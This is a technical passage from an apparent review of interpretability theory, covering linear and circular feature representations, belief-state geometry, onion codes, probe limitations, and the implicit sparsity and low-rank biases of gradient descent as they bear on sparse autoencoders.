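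More tasks may help because of the algebra of log-odds. Suppose two tasks require the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the underlying variables. If the network computes both outputs as weighted sums of the hidden vector's entries, then x₁ is also such a weighted sum, because it is half the sum of the two outputs. In general, when task outputs are linear in the variables, every variable is linearly decodable if there are as many independent tasks as variables, which is why the tasks must span the whole space. A yes-or-no task without noise requires less, because the network only has to determine which side of a boundary the input is on. If the input is noisy, the best answer is a probability, which also depends on the distance from the boundary.

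Adding tasks doesn't guarantee alignment, however. If a network must output shape, colour and whether they match, with equal weight, then νy = 1. The same is true if each of the four combinations has its own label, as in neural collapse, where all the classes end up equally far apart. With νy = 1, the linear law gives a final alignment closer to zero than the inputs' alignment, and more layers bring it closer still. For example, if the inputs' alignment is 0.6, the final alignment is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.12 in the last of five.

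### Noisy next-token targets

A language model resembles a multi-task network because it computes the log-odds of many token pairs from the same context embedding. But nobody designs its targets to separate concepts. Each target is one of many tokens that could have followed the context. Yang and colleagues note that νy can therefore be substantial, although inputs with little interaction can compensate because the law depends on the product νxνy. They conjecture that ReLU-like functions suit next-token prediction because they make alignment depend more on the inputs.

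Random variation in the targets should matter less for common concepts, because it averages out over more examples. If the random part of a target has an average squared length of v, then with N training examples it adds about v/N to the squared length of both the signal and the interaction. Suppose the true signal has a squared length of 0.01, the true interaction is zero and v = 0.9. With 100 examples, νy is 0.47 and the targets' alignment is only 0.36. With 10,000 examples, νy is 0.009 and alignment is 0.98. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found, that frequent relations have better linear maps, though they measured a looser kind of linearity.

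More data doesn't remove a genuine interaction. If changing the gender of the person in a context shifts probability from "he" to "she" in the same way regardless of the rest of the context, the targets are aligned. But if it replaces "king" with "queen" in royal contexts and "man" with "woman" in common ones, the two changes are perpendicular because they involve different tokens, so νy = 1. The linear law implies that concepts expressed through the same words everywhere should align better than concepts whose wording depends on context. The Gemma 4 experiment can't test this because it used isolated words.

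The prediction may also fail for language models because the law assumes squared error, which compares probabilities, whereas a softmax with cross-entropy responds to log-odds. In the latent concept model of Jiang and colleagues, the difference between king and queen does become parallel to the difference between man and woman, even though the two pairs involve different tokens.

The theory also doesn't explain how a network constructs a concept. If the signal has zero strength in the inputs, then b = 0 and the signal never appears in the hidden layer of a linear network. For example, a weighted sum of separate word vectors can't show whether a statement is true, because truth depends on how the subject and its attribute are paired. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, truth became linearly decodable only after a normalization step, which is nonlinear. Yang and colleagues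 acknowledge that their solutions are difficult to extend to deep nonlinear networks, where such a concept would have to form.

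## Features that are not single directions

The derivations so far mostly concern concepts with two values, such as male and female. For these, the change from one value to the other is a single vector, and the question is whether that vector stays the same across contexts. The day of the week has seven values in a cycle, so it is less obvious what direction would represent it.

### Circles for weekdays and months

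*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. In an idealized version, day k has the coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The step from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees each time, and the seven steps add up to zero, so no single direction means "one day later". Individual days can still be decoded linearly, because a probe that points towards Monday gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day.

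Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, and dog breeds are mutually exclusive. A circle's two coordinates meet neither condition, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, so they do not count as two separate features.

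Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping the dictionary vectors of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters and scoring each cluster for irreducibility. The clusters for weekdays, twentieth-century years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

They also tested whether the circles affect the model's answers, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with its average had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can evidently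 form them without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

### From cyclic co-occurrence to a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circles from word co-occurrence. It starts from the earlier result that word2vec-like models learn the strongest components of a co-occurrence table M. It adds the premise that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart the months are in the year. Anyone with the corpus can check this premise by counting, and the paper reports that it describes real text well.

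Number the months from 0 to 11 and let C(d) be the entry for two months that are d months apart. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. Now multiply the table by a wave that completes k cycles a year, cos(2πkj/12) for month j. The result for month i is

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12),

where d runs over all 12 shifts. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but these cancel because C is the same for shifts forwards and backwards. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table, and so is the matching sine wave, with the same strength λₖ.

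Suppose that C halves with every month of distance, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The strengths are then:

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λₖ | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The component with zero cycles is the same for every month, so it doesn't separate them. The strongest of the others are the sine and cosine with one cycle a year, which account for 44% of the variation among the months. Plotting the months on these two gives a circle. The pair with two cycles a year accounts for another 22%, so in more dimensions the circle has ripples. For concepts whose ends don't meet, such as historical years, the same approach predicts an open, rippled curve.

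Parallel differences and circles thus have a common explanation. Independent binary attributes produce parallelograms in the model of Korchinski and colleagues, and a cyclic variable produces a circle. Deriving either shape from the loss also requires an assumption about the text.

The circle also remains after the statistics that seemed to create it are removed. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order (they excluded "May", which is ambiguous). The reason is the same as for "king" and "queen": co-occurrences with other words, here seasonal ones such as "ski" and "beach", still show each month's place in the year.

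The proofs cover word embeddings. The predicted shapes also match activations in large language models, but the theory doesn't explain how context changes those shapes. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer.

### Why continuous concepts curve

Some features, such as a year or a colour, can vary continuously. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a reason why a model might represent such a feature as a curved line or surface (a manifold). If a model represents a feature z along a straight line, a weighted sum of its activations can produce only functions of the form a + bz. If it uses the curve (z, z²), a weighted sum can also produce z − z², which is largest at z = ½ and so detects values near ½. The curve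 has no fixed concept direction, but its bend lets a weighted sum compute more functions. Like other arguments from linear reading, this one describes a benefit but doesn't prove that training finds it.

Modell and colleagues also explain how distance along a curve can match distance in the concept. Suppose the representations have length 1, and the cosine similarity of two nearby values at distance d is g(d²), where g is a smooth decreasing function with g(0) = 1. The squared distance between their representations is then

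2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in the concept, but the straight-line distance between two points far apart on it need not be. In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a method for finding such features, the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations to predict a fixed quantity, such as a release year. The Manifold Probe instead searches for all the smooth functions of the year that such a sum can predict, then estimates the direction the model uses for each. In Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, it found functions that separate the decades, and some were easier to predict than the year itself. Steering the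 activations along the resulting curve influenced which release year the model gave.

### Points between the days

A fitted curve also passes through points where there are no data, and these points may have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects.

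Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Time of day seems to have a separate direction, while the circle holds seven separate states. This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which derives one position for each word and does not describe the space in between. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

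Models may not do the arithmetic on the circle either. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The sum appeared at layer 18, but a circle for the answer month appeared only in layers 22–25.

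This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because a model can read the starting month from a circle without rotating around it to find the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the model also uses circular codes for the sum, representing it by its positions in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, so the addition does not rely only on isolated directions.

### Belief states

A different argument for multidimensional features starts from what a model needs to know to predict well. Suppose a hidden Markov process generates the text, meaning that it moves among hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. The best predictor has to track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If ηᵢ is the current probability of state i, then after token x the new probability of state j is proportional to

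Σᵢ ηᵢ P(x, j | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process emits x and moves to j from i.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. A predictor that starts with no information and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. One that sees "10" can't tell whether the next token is the 0 or the 1 of the pattern. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a ¼ chance of being 0 in the second. To predict that later token, the model must distinguish two histories that have the same next-token log-odds. The theorems about the output layer don't cover this distinction.

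Belief states also fit poorly with the idea of a concept direction. The probabilities of the hidden states add up to 1, so one can't change unless another does. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and the beliefs that actually occur can form an intricate pattern inside it.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the current state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on data they hadn't used to fit it. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent everything to the centre of the triangle. In a second process, many different beliefs gave the same next-token probabilities. The last layer no longer distinguished them all, but the activations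 of all layers together did. Distances between these combined activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

The theory explains why the information must be present, but not why the map is linear, which was an empirical finding. An invertible distortion of the triangle would preserve the same information.

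### Onion codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that uses a vector's size instead of its direction. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden vector.

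The idea works even in one dimension. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 or −1, and let

h = x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4.

The sign of h equals x₁, because the other two terms add up to at most ¾. After the network outputs x₁ and subtracts it, the sign of the remainder equals x₂, and so on. The network peels off one layer at a time, hence the name "onion". But a linear probe for x₂ gets at most six of the eight combinations right.

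In this simplified version, h is a weighted sum of the features, so the code is a linear representation by Elhage and colleagues' definition. Csordás and colleagues call it non-linear because positions share directions, and no linear subspace isolates one position.

To identify the code in each network, they tried to replace one stored token with another, using edits that assumed different codes. The "pairs" edit assumes a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

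| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks lack room for 270 separate directions, one for each combination of token and position. How the network reads its memory also matters. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own previous outputs, and so couldn't peel off layers, learned linear codes. The onion code is a counterexample to the claim that networks store everything in separate directions, but a narrow one. It suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether transformers learn one.

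### When the wrong feature is to blame

A defender of linearity can reply that a probe failed because the researcher chose the wrong feature. The best support for this is the Othello model that Lee and colleagues describe, where linear probes for "mine" and "yours" did far better than those for "black" and "white".

Let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let q be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. Then m = pq is 1 when the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, and −1 otherwise. If the network stores m and p along two directions, the colour is their product, q = mp, which no weighted sum of m and p can give. The difference in probe accuracy is therefore evidence about which feature the network stores. Apart from the probe results, labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rules for legal moves are then the same for both players.

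If researchers can redefine a feature after seeing the activations, without independent support for the new definition, they can reconcile the linear representation hypothesis with any result. For every direction w, the number w · h is a property of the input that the network represents linearly by construction, so they will always find a feature that works. Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about the weak form of the hypothesis. A redefinition is informative if it is simple, has independent support and predicts something new. For example, an edit along the "mine" direction should change which moves the Othello model treats as legal.

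The weekday circle shows how the claim can weaken more gradually. The sine and cosine of the angle around it can each be decoded linearly, and Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in that it lies in a small subspace. But if each of n values has one fixed vector, the vectors fit in n − 1 dimensions whatever the network has learned. Seven weekday vectors would therefore fit in six dimensions in any case, so it is informative that they fit in two.

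### Why unrestricted probes prove too little

Researchers can use more flexible probes to look for nonlinear codes. Csordás and colleagues note that, in principle, any one-to-one map of the hidden vector can define features to intervene on. But if the map is unrestricted, the interventions can support false accounts of how the network works.

Suppose a layer stores shape and colour as h = (s, c), where each is 1 or −1, and later layers compute whether the two match (sc = 1). A researcher claims that this layer has already computed the match, and tests the claim using a map from h to the features (sc, c), which is one-to-one on the four possible inputs. The researcher changes sc, keeps c and maps the result back to activations, which flips s. The later layers then give the opposite answer, as predicted. The test succeeds even though the layer contains only shape and colour, because the map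 did the multiplication. A linear probe would have revealed the error, since no weighted sum with a threshold gets sc right for more than three of the four inputs.

The same trick works for many algorithms. Suppose the network solves the task, the layer has a different activation for every input, and every edited combination of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a real input. A flexible map can then translate each edit into the activation for the corresponding input, and the network will answer correctly. Correct answers after these edits therefore show that the network solves the task, but not which algorithm it uses.

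Linear probes are useful even if the linear representation hypothesis is false. A linear probe can't do much computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation. In a 2019 study cited by Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning recovered distances in the grammatical structure of sentences with a probe that they kept linear so that it wouldn't learn to parse. Feucht and colleagues relied on a similar restriction to find that Llama-3.1-8B adds at layer 18. They looked for each variable in a linear subspace of at most 16 dimensions, because an unrestricted map could have computed the sum itself as soon as both numbers were present.

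Looking only for linear features can miss how a network stores information. Csordás and colleagues studied a recurrent network with 64 units that repeated 97% of sequences correctly, but neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one could recover the sequences from its hidden vector. They found the code after noticing that the network's gates closed gradually as it read the sequence. They then built a probe that removes one scaled token at a time, and it recovered the sequences almost perfectly.

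## When gradient descent prefers sparse or low-rank solutions

The derivations so far concern linearity. Research on sparsity has mostly started from the simpler question of whether gradient descent selects a solution with few nonzero weights when many solutions fit the data equally well. With the loss (a + b − 2)², gradient descent stopped at (1, 1) rather than the sparser (2, 0). The answer can change if each weight is computed from several trainable numbers, as in a network with more than one layer.

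### Weights that grow in proportion to their size

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in which each weight is a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The prediction is still w · x, but gradient descent adjusts u and v rather than w. The model is a version of the diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own hidden units and there is no nonlinearity.

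Suppose a linear model with weights w is trained on one example, x = (2, 1), with target y = 2. Every w with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it. The solution with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is (1, 0), and the solution with the smallest L2 norm (the root of the sum of squares) is (0.8, 0.4). Ordinary gradient descent on w, starting from zero, always moves along x, so it keeps w₁ twice as large as w₂ and stops at (0.8, 0.4).

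To see what changes with u and v, let e = y − w · x be the remaining error and e²/2 the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

duᵢ/dt = 2e xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2e xᵢvᵢ,

so each number changes in proportion to its own size. If they all start at α, and S is the integral of e over training, then

wᵢ = α² [exp(4xᵢS) − exp(−4xᵢS)].

When α is small, the negative exponential soon becomes negligible. Because x₁ is twice x₂, the growth factor of w₁ is the square of the growth factor of w₂. To get from α² to 1, w₁ has to grow by a factor of 1/α². In the same time w₂ grows only by a factor of 1/α, which takes it from α² to α. Solving the equations for several values of α gives:

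| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

The same equations reveal what gradient descent minimizes. At the end of training, arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) equals 4S times xᵢ. A convex function Q(w) reaches its minimum among the solutions that fit the data where its derivatives are a common multiple of the xᵢ. The final w therefore minimizes the function whose derivative with respect to wᵢ is arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²), which is

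Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

In the lazy regime, where α is large, z is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q behaves like the squared L2 norm. When α is small, z is large and q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. The logarithm varies little across weights of ordinary size, so Q behaves like the L1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for any number of training examples, provided training reaches zero error.

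A small L1 norm doesn't guarantee sparsity. In the opening example, the solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same L1 norm, and equal starting values still lead to (1, 1). The starting values may also have to be extremely small. If x = (1.1, 1) and y = 1.1, the minimum-L1 solution is still (1, 0), but w₂ ends at 0.01 only if α is about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues show that this problem is specific to two-layer models. Approaching the L1 solution can require an exponentially small α with squares, but only a polynomially small one with cubes or higher powers. With w = u³ − v³, an α of about 0.02 is enough here.

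The bias helps when the true weights are sparse. If r of d true weights are nonzero, the minimum-L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of d. But ordinary networks may not get the full benefit, because Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments with ReLU networks that the standard size of the starting weights is just outside the lazy regime. A network with 5,000 hidden units misclassified about 1.4% of handwritten digits when its starting weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times that size. It fitted the training data perfectly in both cases. These experiments measured test error, so they don't establish that the better networks were sparser.

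### Few large singular values

In a network whose layers mix their inputs, individual weights depend on the choice of coordinates, so theorists study singular values instead. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, so a low-rank matrix has a sparse list of singular values even if none of its entries are zero.

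The standard test is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the visible ones. Writing the unknown matrix as a product W₂W₁ and fitting the visible entries amounts to training a two-layer linear network. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar et al., 2017) found that gradient descent usually finds a solution with a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm. The paper conjectured that gradient descent reaches the minimum nuclear norm exactly if the steps are small enough, the starting weights approach zero and the factors are large enough to allow any rank.

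Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived an equation for each singular value σ of a product of N matrices. If the layers start in balance, as they nearly do when all the weights are close to zero, then

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) p,

where p is the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. For N = 1 the factor in front of p is constant. For N = 2 it is 2σ, so σ grows exponentially, much like the squared weights in the regression. For larger N, small singular values start even more slowly and then speed up more abruptly.

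For example, let two singular values start at 0.001, keep their directions fixed, and suppose p is always twice as large for one as for the other. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached:

| Depth N | Slower singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.004 |

If the faster-growing singular value can fit the data alone, the error is gone before the slower one has grown, and the result is nearly rank 1.

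This dependence on depth is a problem for the nuclear-norm conjecture. Gunasekar and colleagues had proved it for measurements that commute (a condition on the matrices that define the algorithm's observations), and Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any depth. On this theory, depth should make no difference. But when Arora and colleagues completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from few entries, networks of depth 3 and 4 were more accurate than those of depth 2. At every depth, the networks' solutions also had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. With many visible entries, the minimum-rank and minimum-nuclear-norm solutions coincide, so those cases can't distinguish the two explanations.

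### Counterexamples to a simple rule

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that norm minimization cannot explain in general which solutions gradient descent prefers. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with the visible entries w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0. Minimizing the nuclear norm sets the hidden entry w₁₁ to zero, and minimizing any other norm keeps w₁₁ within some bounded range. But as w₁₁ grows, one singular value grows with it and the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

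By the equation above, a singular value of a product of two or more matrices shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant keeps its starting sign. If that sign is positive, w₁₁w₂₂ stays larger than w₁₂w₂₁. Training brings w₁₂w₂₁ to 1 and w₂₂ to 0, so w₁₁ must grow without limit. When w₂₂ is 0.01, w₁₁ is above about 100. Every norm goes to infinity while the matrix approaches rank 1. The determinant starts out positive half the time under common random initializations.

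*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4 × 4 counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture, which says that gradient descent from a vanishingly small start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The matrix has six known entries, each 1 or 100. It can be completed with rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, or with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent from such a start reaches the rank-1 solution.

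Rank fits these cases better than any norm, but the rule fails once the network has a nonlinearity. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) considers a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, trained on only two examples. The examples' inputs could be about (0.71, 0.70) and (−0.71, 0.70), which are slightly more than 90 degrees apart. Neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each respond to a different example, so a suitable output layer can fit any two targets. The first weight matrix then has rank 1.

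Gradient descent doesn't find this solution. A neuron that is active on only one example receives updates that are multiples of that example's input, so it grows along that input rather than along (1, 0). For inputs between 90 and 180 degrees apart and independent targets of length 1, Timor and colleagues prove that if training starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first weight matrix has rank 2. They also prove that, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the starting weights do, the matrix isn't close to rank 1. The network is tiny, but two inputs in random directions meet the angle condition half the time.

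### Weight decay

Practitioners usually add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In the simplest case it acts like a penalty on the sum of their squares. In a multilayer network, this amounts to a different penalty on the function the network computes. If w = uᴰ, where u is the trainable number, a penalty of u² is a penalty of |w|^(2/D) on w. For D = 2 this is the L1 norm. For D = 3, the penalty is about 1.59 for the solution (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so weight decay favours the sparse solution even though both have the same L1 norm. Gradient descent may still not reach it, since weights that start equal stay equal. Woodworth and colleagues found that without weight decay, gradient descent favours the smallest L1 norm in the small-α limit at every depth.

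The same calculation applies to the singular values of a deep linear network. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has a penalty proportional to 1.01 at depth 2, 1.40 at depth 10 and 1.91 at depth 100. At great depth, a tiny singular value adds nearly as much to the penalty as a large one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values.

Timor and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks. They measure each weight matrix by its stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 10/9, close to 1 because one direction dominates. Suppose a sufficiently deep network fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Then the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of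 its squared singular values), averaged over the layers, is close to 1, its value for a rank-1 matrix. For classification, the maximum-margin bias leads to the same conclusion without weight decay. For squared error, Timor and colleagues note that gradient descent isn't known to find the smallest-weight network on its own.

### Noise from large steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, and the resulting noise can also produce sparsity. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that, with squared error, a step on one random example exactly equals a step on the whole data set after adding certain random errors to the labels. The added errors are proportional to the network's current error, so the noise dies out as the network fits the data. If the steps are large,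 however, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, which keeps the loss, and therefore the noise, roughly constant.

In a diagonal network this noise is multiplicative, meaning that its effect on each number is proportional to the size of the numbers paired with it. Suppose noise multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average doesn't change, but one step up and one step down leave 75% of the original. After 20 steps, ten up and ten down, only about 6% remains. The gradient pulls weights needed to fit the data back up, while unnecessary weights keep shrinking. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved in 2022 that a similar process finds the sparsest solution in diagonal networks, under the usual conditions for recovering sparse weights.

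For other networks this is a conjecture. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, changing a neuron's outgoing weight affects the output in proportion to the neuron's activation. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore expect the noise to reduce the number of examples on which each neuron is active, as far as is possible while still fitting the data. This prediction is about activations, and in one of their small networks a simpler solution emerged because activations, rather than weights, became zero.

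They tested the conjecture on DenseNets, deep image classifiers with ReLUs, without weight decay. They measured the average share of neurons in a layer that are active on an input, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. Longer training with large steps lowered it further. Part of the decrease could come from neurons becoming duplicates of one another rather than inactive, since either change lowers the measure. In diagonal networks, large steps without the noise generally failed to reach the sparsest solution, so both large steps and noise seem necessary. We can't tell from image classifiers whether the same happens in language models, which usually train with Adam.

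### A balance between noise and weight decay

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) combines noise and weight decay in one theory, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It applies to a layer that computes h = Wa from its input a, with g as the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. Under the hypothesis, WWᵀ and the averages of hhᵀ and ggᵀ over the data become proportional to one another during training. The hypothesis also includes matching relations for the layer's input.

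To derive this, they ask how one SGD step changes hhᵀ. Let η be the step size, γ the strength of weight decay and z the squared length of a, assumed to be about the same for all inputs. If the average of hhᵀ has stopped changing, and a itself hardly changes any more, then

0 = z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) − 2γE[hhᵀ] + ηz²E[ggᵀ],

where E is the average over the training data. The part with ghᵀ is the effect of learning, the part with γ is the contraction from weight decay, and the part with η is the expansion from gradient noise. At a point where the average weight update is zero, E[gaᵀ] equals γW. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the learning part into 2zγWWᵀ, which leaves a fixed relation between the three matrices. Nothing in the derivation depends on the loss function or on what the rest of the network computes.

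Proportionality also requires the average of WWᵀ to stop changing. Ziyin and colleagues point out that both conditions can hold at once only if the individual updates stop varying, which SGD usually prevents. They consider this conflict the main reason the hypothesis fails in practice. They predict that when it fails, the matrices are related by powers instead of being proportional, and they report that layers of the same network often follow different relations.

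When all the relations hold, E[hhᵀ] is a multiple of a projection matrix. The layer then uses only some of its dimensions, and uses them equally. This is a low-rank result, but it doesn't determine whether the features are sparse. A feature that is always 1 or −1 has a mean square of 1. So does a feature that is 10 or −10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Two independent features on perpendicular axes therefore produce the same E[hhᵀ] whether they are dense or sparse. Rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the matrix either, so it can't be used to identify which directions are the features.

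### Silent neurons

A ReLU neuron with random weights and symmetrically distributed inputs is active about half the time. In deep networks trained with SGD, far fewer than half of the ReLU activations are usually nonzero, according to a 2021 review by Hoefler and colleagues that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite. Training seems to make neurons active less often, and step size may be one cause.

Most recent language models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so this count no longer works. GELU, for example, turns an input of −3 into about −0.004, which isn't zero but has almost no effect on later layers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) therefore examines how robust models are to sparse activations in their feed-forward layers. It finds common patterns across model families, including language models that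 generate text by diffusion, and reports that the potential for sparsity grows with model size. Tolerance for removing small activations is weaker evidence about training than exact zeros, because a model might use many small activations and still tolerate losing them.

Of the results about training, those on sparse neuron activations come closest to the assumptions behind SAEs. A feed-forward layer adds the vector Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ to the residual stream, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ its outgoing weights. The layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors vⱼ are overcomplete, meaning they outnumber the dimensions. If few neurons are active, the layer's contribution is a sparse sum of vectors from an overcomplete set, which is the same form as an SAE's reconstruction.

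But the neurons may not be the features. A layer could represent a token's position in the text with 100 neurons that each respond to a different 1% of positions. Each neuron would be inactive 99% of the time, even though the feature they encode is present on every input. Conversely, a feature that occurs on 1% of inputs could activate every neuron in the layer. If it never occurs together with other features, the layer has sparse features but dense activations on those inputs. Researchers use SAEs because they don't expect the neurons to be the right components, so an SAE has to find the directions and the sparse values at the same time.

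### Low-rank activations with dense features

A layer with low-rank weights doesn't necessarily have low-rank activations. In the rank-1 solution that Timor and colleagues construct, the two neurons produce activations of the form (a, 0) and (0, b), which together have rank 2.

When activations do have low rank, the features behind them may still never be zero. Suppose a layer with four neurons represents two features along the directions v₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0):

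| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Activation h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (1, 3, 2, 0) |
| B | 2 | 1 | (2, 3, 1, 0) |
| C | 3 | 1 | (3, 4, 1, 0) |
| D | 1 | 3 | (1, 4, 3, 0) |

The activations have a rank of only 2 in a four-dimensional layer, and one neuron is always inactive, but both features are active on every input.

An SAE could still describe these activations sparsely. With four units, it can give each input its own unit, with a dictionary vector that points along that input's activation. This reconstructs every activation exactly, and the L1 penalty for input A is λ times the length of its activation, or about 3.74λ. With the two true features, the penalty would be 3√2λ, or about 4.24λ, and it would also be higher for the other three inputs. The SAE's loss is therefore lower with four sparse units than with the two dense features that the layer represents. A bias towards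 low rank can't prevent this, because it limits how many dimensions a layer uses but doesn't affect how often a property occurs in the data.

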